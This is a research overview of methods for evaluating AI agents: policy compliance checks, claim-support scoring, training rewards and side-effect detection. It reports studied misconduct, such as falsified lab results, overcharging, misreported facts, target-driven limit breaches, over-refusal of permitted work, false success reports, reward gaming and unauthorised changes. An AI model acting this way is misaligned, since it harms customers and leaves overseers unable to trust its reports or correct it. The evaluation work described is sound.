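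| What if the log lacks the fact? | The manager approved the discount by phone | The owner of the pricing policy decides whether that counts, and the database administrator adds a field to record it |

If nobody asks, the engineer who codes the check settles all six, perhaps without noticing.

The way a policy rule is interpreted can greatly change the result. The airline policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before making a change. Yu and colleagues found that 66.3% of one agent's changes broke the policy if every change needed its own confirmation, but 36.8% did if one "yes" could cover several changes.

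Agents may also have trouble applying exceptions. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of agents whose memory held withdrawn instructions, agents broke a rule against deleting backups in 46.1% of trials, compared with 4.6% for the other four explicit prohibitions. Only the backup rule had an exception, for written approval from the chief information security officer. But it was also the only rule for which the withdrawn text included a claim to take precedence, so the exception may not explain the higher rate.

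Even when a company decides to add up a customer's discounts, violations are hard to catch because no single call breaks the rule. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated several service agents that could each give a customer credit up to a local limit, while the company capped the total. The permitted credits can add up to more than the cap even when the agents resolve the customer's case. Catching this requires checking the customer's whole payment history, including credits granted by other agents.

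When the log lacks a fact, a grader needs an answer other than "complied" or "violated". *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives its judge such an answer for missing rules. The judge first looks for a policy that clearly applies to the request. If it finds none, it records "no match" and stops.

AI models can draft the conditions, but their drafts need testing. Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules that a model extracted from the airline policy and 13% of those from the retail policy. For example, the model turned a requirement to authenticate customers first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the authentication tools.

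Simple checks against the list of tools caught these defects, but they can't catch a rule that runs correctly but means the opposite of the policy. For example, a telecom policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The system turned this into a ban on requesting payment *while* a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying the rule on earlier runs that had passed the benchmark. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those runs.

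### What the agent did and what it said

An agent can keep to the discount rule and still mislead the customer, for instance by claiming that the company never gives more than 10%. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, a March paper from the travel technology company Amadeus, introduce Procedure-Aware Evaluation, which grades actions and statements separately. It makes four comparisons:

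- **Policy compliance:** did the agent's actions follow the policy?
- **Policy faithfulness:** did the agent describe the policy correctly?
- **Execution consistency:** did the agent do what it claimed to do?
- **Data faithfulness:** did the facts it gave the customer match what the tools returned?

Two further criteria cover whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered their questions. All six are hard gates:

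gated success = benchmark success × the six criteria, each scored 0 or 1

Cao and colleagues call a run a "corrupt success" if it passes the benchmark but fails at least one of the six. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, which grades mainly by the final state of the database. Each model attempted each task four times. The table shows the results in percent.

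| Model | Domain | Success → gated | Pass^4 → gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79 → 58 | 58 → 24 |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60 → 44 | 44 → 18 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61 → 27 | 31 → 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48 → 30 | 28 → 6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68 → 16 | 46 → 3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40 → 9 | 18 → 2 |

Between 27% (GPT-5) and 78% (Mistral on airline tasks) of the reported successes were corrupt. Reliability over four runs fell to between 2% and 24%. The gates also changed the ranking on retail tasks, where Mistral had beaten Kimi.

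Some of the hidden failures are serious. In one run, Mistral quoted a customer $69 for an upgrade, got the customer's agreement and then charged $209. The final booking was correct, so the run passed. In another, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the profile, which listed a regular membership, and still wrote "Gold member" in its summary for the human taking over the case. The database hadn't changed, so this run passed too.

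The headline range includes successes in which the agent took no forbidden action. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 corrupt successes on the airline tasks by hand and recorded a policy compliance error in only 50. Most of the rest involved misstatements. The gates also give every violation equal weight, so an unsupported remark about baggage counts as much as the $209 charge. A company that wants to know how often agents break its rules should report policy compliance separately.

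### How far to trust the GPT-5 judge

GPT-5 judged all six criteria, with access to the policy, the task's expected outcome and the full transcript. In the manual review, Cao and colleagues confirmed 94–95% of the airline cases GPT-5 had flagged, depending on the agent. The seven false alarms included a dispute over wording ("forfeited" instead of "non-refundable") and cases where GPT-5 counted a fault in the simulation against the agent. They were far too few to explain the drop in the airline scores.

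The review covered only flagged successes, so it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. This makes the comparison between models less certain, because the judge, GPT-5, also graded its own runs and came out best. GPT-5 may be the best of the three at following policy, but a second judge from another company would have made the ranking more convincing.

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) reports a lower figure using a program as the judge. Of 98 successful τ²-bench airline runs by another model, Gemma 4 26B, 17 broke at least one coded rule. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the models and test versions differ and the program didn't check what the agent said. But successful runs broke rules in both, so the problem doesn't depend on using a model as the judge.

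The transcripts also revealed flaws in τ-bench itself. In one task, a customer with a family emergency asks to cancel a ticket that the airline's policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel. GPT-5 refused and offered a new booking for $186, which the policy permits. The customer agreed, but the simulator ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make the booking. Cao and colleagues identify three faults here:

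- The task's author had not foreseen a new booking as a legitimate outcome.
- The written criteria would have accepted the new booking, but the database comparison would have rejected it.
- The run passed only because the conversation ended too early.

GPT-5 did break one instruction in this run when it transferred the customer to a colleague after the customer had refused. But if the run had not ended early, the benchmark would have failed GPT-5 for making the booking, its most helpful action.

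### When a target conflicts with a rule

The τ-bench agents had no sales target. A company's agent might, and the easiest way to meet it could be an unapproved 15% discount.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested how targets affect compliance. Eight models each managed a simulated portfolio for 30 rounds, with a limit on how much of one asset they could hold. The target for returns stayed fixed in one version and rose every ten rounds in the other. No model broke the limit under the fixed target, or in the first ten rounds under the rising one. In the next ten rounds, no permitted trade could reach the rising target, and the average violation rate was 87.5%. Only the target differed between the two versions, so it must have caused the violations.

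In separate tests of single decisions, all eight models refused when a user asked them outright to exceed the limit. When given only a return target, two models exceeded the limit in more than 90% of their trades. A test made up only of improper requests would not have detected these violations.

Models differ widely in how often they break rules to meet a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025, since updated with 2026 models) tested twelve models in 40 scenarios with a performance target. The share of runs with an intentional violation, as judged by a panel of models, ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. In one scenario, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. MiniMax-M2.7 overwrote the lab results of 25 ineligible patients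 so that they would qualify, and described the original results as data entry errors.

How a company words the rule can also matter. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) told purchasing agents that a regulation required them to use certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt stated only the rule. Its compliance fell to 34% when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Several other models complied at the same rate with both prompts. Across all combinations of wording and fines, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model.

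Adding an incentive can make models less likely to give in to pressure. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, as auditors under pressure to change an estimate. They gave in during 194 of 1,484 trials when the message was neutral, but only 52 of 1,484 when it hinted at a career benefit. The models seem to have recognised the offer as a threat to their independence. An ordinary sales target is less obviously improper, so this result doesn't show that the same models would resist one.

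A useful test of the discount rule would give the agent the same customer twice, once with a target it can meet at 10% off and once with a target it can meet only at 15% off.

### Training on compliance verdicts

A check that blocks a forbidden call doesn't stop the agent from trying it again on the next task. In Policy-Verified Self-Training, published in October, Yu uses the verdicts from the *NOMOS* checks to change the model itself. The reward for a run is

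reward = u − λv

where u is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't, v is the number of calls the check would have blocked, and λ is the penalty for each one.

Yu uses this formula to sort runs, not as a direct training objective. A run becomes a good example only if it completes the task (u = 1) without violations (v = 0). A run on the same task with at least one violation becomes a bad example. The number of violations beyond the first doesn't affect the sorting, so λ doesn't need a value. This avoids a weakness of the formula, which can score a run that breaks policy above one that follows it. If λ were 0.5, completing the task with one violation would score 0.5, while obeying the policy and failing would score 0.

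The model first learns from the good examples alone, then from pairs of one good and one bad run. This second stage uses direct preference optimisation, which makes the good run more likely relative to the bad one. Each bad run stops right after the forbidden call, to focus the correction on that step.

Yu trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on banking, travel and office tasks from AgentDojo, a test with malicious instructions hidden in the data the agent reads. The table shows results on tasks not used in training.

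| Training | Runs with a violation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 35.5% |
| Good examples only | 28.8% | 40.2% |
| Pairs, with bad runs that failed but broke no rule | 31.9% | 41.0% |
| Pairs, with any failed runs as bad runs | 20.2% | 45.1% |
| Pairs, with bad runs that broke a rule | 10.3% | 39.9% |

The most informative comparison is between the models at 10.3% and 31.9%. Both learned from pairs and had the same good examples available, so the violations in the bad runs explain most of the difference. The 31.9% model had fewer pairs (73 against 113), but a version trained on 73 violating pairs did even better than the 10.3% model, at 6.2%.

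The same check selected the training examples and scored the trained model. If the check applies the policy incorrectly, the model learns the error and its score still improves.

The average also obscures a loss of useful work. On the travel tasks, violations fell from 45.2% to zero, but the share of tasks completed halved, from 33.3% to 16.7%. The two travel test tasks that required a change both needed a new calendar event. Instead of learning when it may create calendar events, the agent learned to stop creating them altogether, and its success on those two tasks fell from 64.3% to zero.

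In a similar experiment on τ²-bench's airline tasks, the trained agent made no booking changes in 60 conversations, so it had no violations. It still passed 31.7% of the time because some tasks require no change.

Yu concludes that the training data must show each restricted action in both permitted and forbidden situations. This is necessary but evidently not sufficient, because the collected runs included 25 legitimate calendar events. The check must also recognise permitted actions. It marked 71 successful training runs as violations, and in 26 of them it had blocked the change the user asked for.

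### Refusing permitted work

Agents also refuse permitted work without any such training. Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, sort long conversations by whether the policy permitted the action and whether the agent took it:

| | Agent acts | Agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy permits the action | Safe completion | Over-refusal |
| Policy forbids the action | Unsafe completion | Correct refusal |

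Among 13 models, Mistral Large 3 had the highest rates of both over-refusal (33%) and unsafe completion (58%), and GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest of both (7% and 2%). So a company doesn't necessarily have to accept more of one error to reduce the other.

A compliance test made up only of forbidden requests gives full marks to an agent that refuses everything, and one made up only of permitted requests gives full marks to an agent that never checks for approval. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by pairing cases. The two cases in a pair have the same request, document and tool, and the value of one field determines whether the agent has permission. An agent passes the pair only if it acts in the permitted case and refuses in the forbidden one, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

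On 135 such pairs, ten models passed an average of 49% when they could see who had written each document and what the user was allowed to do. They failed to carry out 37% of the permitted requests. The reason they gave most often was that the data was sensitive, even though the user had permission to use it. Siu and colleagues calculated that blocking every forbidden call would raise the score only to 63%, because blocking calls doesn't make an agent carry out permitted requests.

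*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* takes a related precaution by counting "no action" separately from compliance. Otherwise, an agent that did nothing in every difficult case would have looked safest.

For the discount rule, one pair could be a 15% quote with and without a valid approval on record. Another could be a quote at exactly 10% and one at 11%, both without approval. The same pairs also test the verifier, since a check that blocks every discounted quote would get all the forbidden cases right but fail all the permitted ones.

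## Checking that claims are supported by evidence

An agent can follow every company policy and still fill the customer brief with statements that the company's records don't support. A program can check the licence figure because somebody specified the table and the calculation beforehand. Nobody knows in advance what else the agent will claim, so the checker has to start from the claims in the brief.

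### From sentences to a supported share

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the text into claims that a checker can judge one at a time.
2. Find the evidence for each claim, either in the source the brief cites or by searching the supplied documents.
3. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is silent.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

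Here are four sentences from the brief:

| Sentence | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "The customer uses 92% of its 200 licences." | Licence table: 200 held, 156 in use | "200 licences": supported. "92%": contradicted |
| "Two support cases are open." | Support system: two open cases | Supported |
| "The contract ends before the customer's new office opens." | Contract: ends on 31 March. Customer's email: the office opens in May | Supported by the two together |
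| "The finance director wants a lower price." | No document mentions this | Silent |

The first sentence contains two claims, so there are five in all. Three have support, which gives a share of 60%.

Neither the contract nor the email is enough on its own to support the third sentence. A checker that compares each claim with one document at a time would reject it, and the share would drop to 40%. The checker should combine evidence from both documents without inventing any. If the email gave no date for the office, the right verdict would be "silent".

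Whether a claim passes also depends on how support is defined. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, researchers marked a claim as fully supported only if the cited sources supported every aspect of it. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a training method for research agents, may give the same verdict when the source supports "most information" in a statement, so a long sentence with one wrong number could pass.

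The share also gives a wrong licence figure the same weight as a wrong street address. The judge in *CompareDR*, a benchmark of research reports (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), instead requests a check only for claims that could affect its verdict.

### True, supported, correctly cited and current

A supported claim can still be false. Four properties of a claim are easy to confuse: whether it is true, whether the supplied documents support it, whether the passage it cites supports it, and whether the cited source is up to date. Each claim below has some of these properties but not others.

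| Claim and citation | True | Supported | Correctly cited | Source current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "78% of licences are in use", citing yesterday's email about training instead of the licence table | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "85% of licences are in use", citing a January report that gives 85%, when the agent had no newer data | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The finance director wants a lower price", as the director told a colleague by phone, citing yesterday's email about training | Yes | No | No | Yes |
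| "The contract ends on 31 May", citing today's customer record, where a colleague mistyped the date, when the agent had no copy of the contract | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the text with the supplied documents tests only the second and third properties. A program can test the fourth by comparing the source's date with the date the underlying data last changed. Checking truth may require evidence from outside the documents. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gives research agents misleading documents and shows that these can lead them to false conclusions.

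Sources can also change after the agent has read them. If a company saves a copy of each source as the agent saw it, it can tell whether a citation was wrong from the start or the page was edited later.

### Citation accuracy in long research reports

The best evidence on citations comes from "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports with references. In the PricewaterhouseCoopers paper *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested 14 models. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic. But the cited page supported the claim in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases. A manager who clicks a few links to see whether they look relevant would miss most of these errors.

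Claims were less well supported when the models could search more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload. Their method may explain part of it, because it scores each claim separately against every source the claim cites. A sentence that correctly combines two sources can fail against both, and longer searches probably produce more such sentences.

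A low score can also have different causes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) examined three open-source systems in which several agents pass information to one another. Among claims that needed a citation, the share supported by the cited sources (citation recall) was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

They then traced each error back to the agent that introduced it. In AI-Q, about 31% of the errors were claims that the agent's own inputs didn't fully support. Most of the others were citation mistakes, such as a missing reference for a claim the agent did have evidence for. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were unsupported claims, often a precise statistic attached to a source that doesn't contain it. Better citation handling would therefore fix many of AI-Q's errors but very few of TrajectoryKit's. Telling AI-Q's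 lead agent not to use uncited information raised recall from 64.5% to 69.6% in a larger test, but the standard errors of 3 to 4 points leave the gain uncertain.

Other benchmarks give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on the 2025 test DeepResearch Bench ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, whose tasks come from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. These tests use different tasks and count different things, so a company can't take any one figure as the error rate to expect. Onweller and colleagues also left out systems that cite internal company documents.

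### How well automatic checkers agree with people

Automatic checkers do well when they are given a claim and a passage to check it against. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a model judge and two people decided whether verbatim quotes supported 70 clinical claims. Any two of the three agreed on 89% to 91% of the claims. In *Peerify* (2026), automatic labels for 300 claims from peer reviews matched the human consensus on 90.3%.

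Checkers agree with people less often when they must also find the evidence or diagnose the error. Hirsch and colleagues' method, which gives each sentence one of six labels, chose the same label as people on 76% of 50 sentences. In *GANDR* (2026), a system for legal answers, the checker matched law-trained annotators on only 45.8% of claims, while the annotators agreed with each other on 88.5%. The checker and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked support but disagreed about which of the four labels applied. Such a checker might still be good enough to choose which claims a person should read.

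Unclear writing accounts for some of the disagreement. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), people and a model judge agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. Removing one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 75%.

A checker can make a different error when it lacks a source. The automatic lookup in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) agreed with people on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish citations that don't exist from those its databases don't cover. Similarly, a checker without access to the support system couldn't tell whether one of the customer's open cases was made up or just missing from its sources, so it also needs the option to answer "cannot assess".

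### VeriGraph: recording the evidence during the run

An agent can make checking easier by recording the support for each claim as it works. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, a June paper from Renmin University of China, build such a record for agents that analyse data by writing Python code. It links claims to data in three ways:

1. The software keeps the raw data and the code, so that anyone can recompute a value.
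2. A command called *bind* turns a computed value into a claim. The agent writes a sentence with a placeholder, such as "{usage}% of licences are in use", and the software inserts the value.
3. A command called *infer* derives a new claim from earlier ones, with a written reason.

For the brief, the code would divide 156 by 200 and *bind* would insert 78%. The agent could then use *infer* to conclude that the customer doesn't need more licences yet. A manager who doubts the conclusion can trace it back to see whether the problem is in the data, the calculation, the wording or the inference. The software can't check whether the wording is right, so the agent could still bind the number of licences held and describe it as the number in use.

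Jin and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 36,000 examples, then with a reward. Leaving out some auxiliary terms, the reward is

reward = 0.40 × share of code steps that ran + 0.15 × average inference score + 0.35 × answer score

A model judge gives each inference +1 if it follows from its premises and a negative score if it doesn't. The answer score is a judge's mark from 0 to 3, divided by 3. Code that merely runs has a larger weight than a correct answer.

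The table shows the average task score on four benchmarks and the share of claims in the answers that a judge found support for.

| System | Task score | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, the same base model without VeriGraph | 62.4 | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0 | 78.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.2 | 73.6% |
| VeriGraph | 73.7 | 87.6% |
| VeriGraph before reward training | 70.4 | 85.3% |
| VeriGraph, rewarded only for the answer | 65.4 | 76.5% |
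| VeriGraph without examples of complete runs | 37.8 | 95.0% |

A small model matched much larger ones on the tasks and supported more of its claims. Most of the improvement in support came before reward training, which added only about two points. Rewarding the answer alone made both scores worse.

The comparison with other systems somewhat favours VeriGraph, because the judge looked for evidence in VeriGraph's own recorded claims but in the full traces of the other tool-using agents. A number that VeriGraph had described wrongly could therefore count as support for its answer. High support also doesn't guarantee usefulness, since the version in the last row had the most support but was by far the least useful.

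### When a reward for support teaches copying

Training on results alone can weaken the link between evidence and answer in other settings too. In *GRACE* (2026), a small Qwen3 model rewarded only for task results got better at the tasks, but the faithfulness of its reasoning to the source text fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both task performance and faithfulness.

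The obvious reward is the share of claims that the evidence supports. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, October 2026) used this reward to train Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from supplied passages, then tried two common defences.

| Reward | Supported share | Text copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
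| Supported share | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Same, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Same, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Each time, the share of supported claims rose and the answers got worse. The model copied sentences and wrote very little else, because copied sentences nearly always have support. When a penalty discouraged copying, the model refused to answer most questions.

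Pham and colleagues instead give a sentence credit only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. Training compares individual sentences, so a copied sentence isn't rewarded for appearing in a good answer. Across four models and five datasets, among sentences the models wrote themselves, the median share that were unsupported fell by 38% and the number that were supported rose by 46%. Human annotators confirmed the improvement for one model, whose unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%.

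This reward gives no credit for declining to answer, and the trained models declined less often even when the passages didn't contain the answer. For the customer brief, the reward would need to give credit when the agent admits a gap, such as a licence table it could not open. It should also allow exact quotation where wording matters, as in a contract clause.

### Scoring completeness as well

A model can also raise its supported share by making fewer claims. One remedy is to reward the amount of supported content. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper from Meta, combine three terms:

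reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims, F is the number that web searches support, and λ and μ are weights. The +1 already favours longer answers a little. An answer whose only claim is supported scores 0.50 on the first term, while an answer with 18 of its 20 claims supported scores 0.86.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B with different combinations of the terms:

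| Reward | Supported share | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.0% | 23.5 | (50%) |
| Support | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and amount | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

Adding the amount term without the preference term produced the best factual scores, but the answers were the least preferred because the model had learned to add true statements that were less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes gave one sentence about him and then a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The preference term largely prevented this, although the study had no human evaluation.

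Graders should therefore judge completeness by what the reader needs. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines precision, the share of claims that are true, with recall, the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes. Suppose the manager needs five facts. A brief whose only claim is one of those facts has 100% precision but 20% recall, an average of 60%. A brief that includes all five facts and gets nine of its ten claims right averages 95%.

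Choosing the five facts for the list is the difficult part. That paper builds its checklist from facts the original model learned in training, which won't work for company records the model wasn't trained on.

### Omissions and contradictory records

If the agent leaves out an angry email from the customer, the records may still support every sentence in the brief. A checker can catch the omission by starting from the records and looking for what the brief leaves out. A program can list the open support cases and search the brief for each one, but finding an important complaint in the emails takes a model or a person.

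*DRBench* (2025) tests agents on company chats, emails and files. It measures how many of the relevant insights a report contains, so omissions lower the score, and also checks whether the report avoids distracting material and whether its claims are factual. People can judge coverage fairly consistently once they have a list of what to look for. In a separate benchmark, *DRBench Pro* (2026), annotators agreed with a κ of 0.84 on whether reports met 3,695 individual criteria.

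A checker has to look for contradicting evidence even after it has found support. Suppose a billing report shows 184 of the customer's 200 licences (92%) in use, while the licence table still shows 78%. A checker that stops at the first supporting document would now pass the original brief despite the contradiction.

Both systems may be right, for instance if one counts licences assigned to staff and the other counts licences staff have used. The owner of the data should decide which figure the brief needs. If the owner hasn't decided, the most useful brief would give both figures and explain where each came from, and a checker that accepts only one number would wrongly fail it.

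Some training rewards also compare claims with one another, as *Thomson* (2026) describes for research agents. This could catch a brief that gives the same figure as 78% on one page and 92% on the next. Like the consistency checks between files, it would miss a wrong figure that appears on both pages.

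## Detecting unwanted side effects

An agent can do damage while writing an accurate, well-supported brief. Suppose it gets the licence figure right, saves the file and fills in the next-step field, but also changes the renewal date in the customer's record from 31 March to 30 April. The brief passes every check, but the sales team may miss the renewal.

A side effect is a change the agent made that the task did not authorise. An agent can cause one even when it does everything the manager wanted. Misuse is different because a person asks for something harmful, such as a copy of the customer list for a competitor, and the agent provides it. Company policy limits all work, but whether a change is a side effect depends on the particular request, so changing a renewal date is proper when somebody asks for it.

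### Comparing the records before and after

For the customer brief, the check has four steps:

1. List what the agent may change: one new file in the given folder, and the next-step field in one customer's record.
2. List the changes to ignore, such as the "last modified" time that the database updates by itself.
3. Copy the folder and the customer database before the run and again afterwards.
4. Compare the copies and examine every difference that neither list covers.

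| Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The given folder contains a new file, the brief | Authorised |
| The next-step field now reads "Offer a training session" | Authorised |
| The customer's record has a new "last modified" time | Ignored |
| The renewal date moved from 31 March to 30 April | Side effect |
| Last year's brief is gone from the folder | Side effect |

The last row depends on what the manager meant. If both briefs had the same file name, the agent may have taken "save it in this folder" as permission to replace the old one. Most managers would disagree, but someone has to decide whether overwriting is allowed before a program can check for it. On a live system, colleagues also edit records during the run, so the program needs the database's change log to separate their edits from the agent's.

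*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) applies this method to copies of four workplace services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. A program compares all the database tables before and after each of 224 tasks. Every change must match a task requirement or affect only fields on the ignore list. Any other change fails the task and reduces its score to zero, even if the agent met every requirement. The nine models tested passed between 29% and 76% of the tasks. Failures include both missed requirements and side effects, so these rates don't show how often agents caused damage.

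The comparison can also run before the changes become permanent. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes *EffectMatch*, a system that checks the actual changes against an approved outcome and blocks any mismatch. On twelve business tasks, it let all the clean runs through and stopped the mismatches in all 39 combinations of task and planted fault. These tests relied on an approved outcome specified beforehand for each task, which is harder to do for a live request.

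### What the comparison misses

Some side effects don't appear in the tables a program compares. Agent-Diff doesn't model notifications, for example, so it wouldn't detect the alerts every guest would get each time an agent moved a meeting, even if the agent later moved it back. A sent email shows up only if the comparison includes the mailbox, and the recipient still has the email even if the agent deletes it from the sent folder.

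An agent can disclose information without changing the company's records, for example by pasting a customer's usage figures into a public search engine. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) points out that evaluations of side effects focus on calls that change data and treat an unnecessary read as, at most, a wasted call.

Agents can also make a change and then reverse it. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that its final-state checks miss a permission that the agent widens and later restores, even though someone could have used it in between. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) avoids this problem by grading against a ledger of every completed action. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, the ledger still records the duplicate.

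Duplicate actions often start with a tool that times out, because the agent can't tell whether its first attempt worked. In Li's simulated services, frontier models repeated an action in 0.5% of runs when they could look up what had happened, but in 56% when the first request was still in progress and a lookup found nothing. Agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something, so their reports are of little use for finding these errors. Changing the tools helped far more than relying on the agents to check. When every tool accepted an identifier that makes a repeat harmless, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of runs.

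A grader therefore needs a record of the agent's actions as well as the two copies of the data.

### SABench: listing what the agent may do

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026) introduces SABench, a benchmark of 201 office tasks built from 47 templates. The tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets, and each contains one of four traps: an ambiguous request, a look-alike target, a change that could spread to other people, or a tempting extra action.

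Each task comes with a goal and a separate list of the writes the user has authorised. A write is an action that changes data or sends a message. A program extracts the successful writes from the trace, replays them on a copy of the starting data to check the goal, and then calculates

side effects = writes the agent made − (authorised writes + routine bookkeeping)

The only action that counts as bookkeeping is marking an email as read when the agent also replies to it, files it or handles it similarly. If a request is ambiguous, the list of authorised writes is empty and the agent should ask a question first.

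In one task, a user asks the agent to respond to a client's complaint about a software timeout. The agent is allowed to send one reply to the client. Four of the eleven models also commented on a linked support ticket, which the program counts as a side effect even though some support teams would welcome the comment.

The formula compares sets of writes, so it can miss repeated ones. If an agent sends the authorised reply twice, it has made only permitted writes, and the duplicate goes unnoticed unless the goal counts replies.

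The table shows the results for all eleven models, in percent. The last column covers only the 45 ambiguous tasks.

| Model | Goal met | Side effects | Acted without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6 | 5.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1 | 7.5 | 26.7 |
| GLM-5 | 89.0 | 11.9 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0 | 12.4 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5 | 12.4 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 13.4 | 31.1 |
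| GPT-5.4-mini | 89.5 | 17.4 | 33.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 85.6 | 18.4 | 37.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0 | 18.9 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6 | 23.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5 | 25.9 | 60.0 |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal about equally often, but DeepSeek caused side effects three times as often.

The headline figure, that 12.8% of successful runs had side effects, overstates how often agents finish a job and also do damage. The ambiguous tasks have no goal to meet, so every run on them counts as successful, including those in which the agent guessed and acted. These guesses account for 192 of the 252 successful runs with side effects. On the unambiguous tasks, 60 of 1,477 successful runs, or 4.1%, still had side effects. About half of all runs with side effects affected someone outside the workspace.

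People mostly agreed with the program about what the user had authorised. Three annotators judged 106 writes and reached a clear majority on 78. The program agreed with the majority on 72 of those and was stricter on the other six. The remaining 28 writes had no clear majority, so what counts as authorised is open to dispute in some cases. A looser rule that allows any extra change to an object the agent may already edit lowers the overall rate of side effects only from 15.2% to 13.3%.

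### Loopholes in the AppWorld and WorkArena verifiers

Many benchmarks have no list of authorised changes, and their verifiers can overlook side effects. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested the verifiers of two widely used benchmarks. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena has agents fill in forms and order items on the business platform ServiceNow.

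The method is a form of mutation testing. Abrich edited a correct run to leave out work, enter a wrong value or add an unrequested change. A separate check then confirmed what had happened to the data, and the benchmark's own verifier graded the edited run.

Both verifiers handled missing and wrong work well. They rejected 252 of 261 such runs, and the other nine turned out to be correct anyway. Unrequested changes were a different matter:

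- **AppWorld:** Abrich repeated the last write in 48 tasks. In six of them, from two templates, the verifier passed a run with a confirmed duplicate, such as a second payment request to the same person. In most of the others, repeating the write had no measurable effect.
- **WorkArena:** Abrich compared correct runs with runs that also filled in a field the task didn't mention. The verifier passed the extra change in all 36 valid comparisons. Another 48 comparisons failed for technical reasons. Running the verifier after every step caught the extra change in 16 of 24 further runs.

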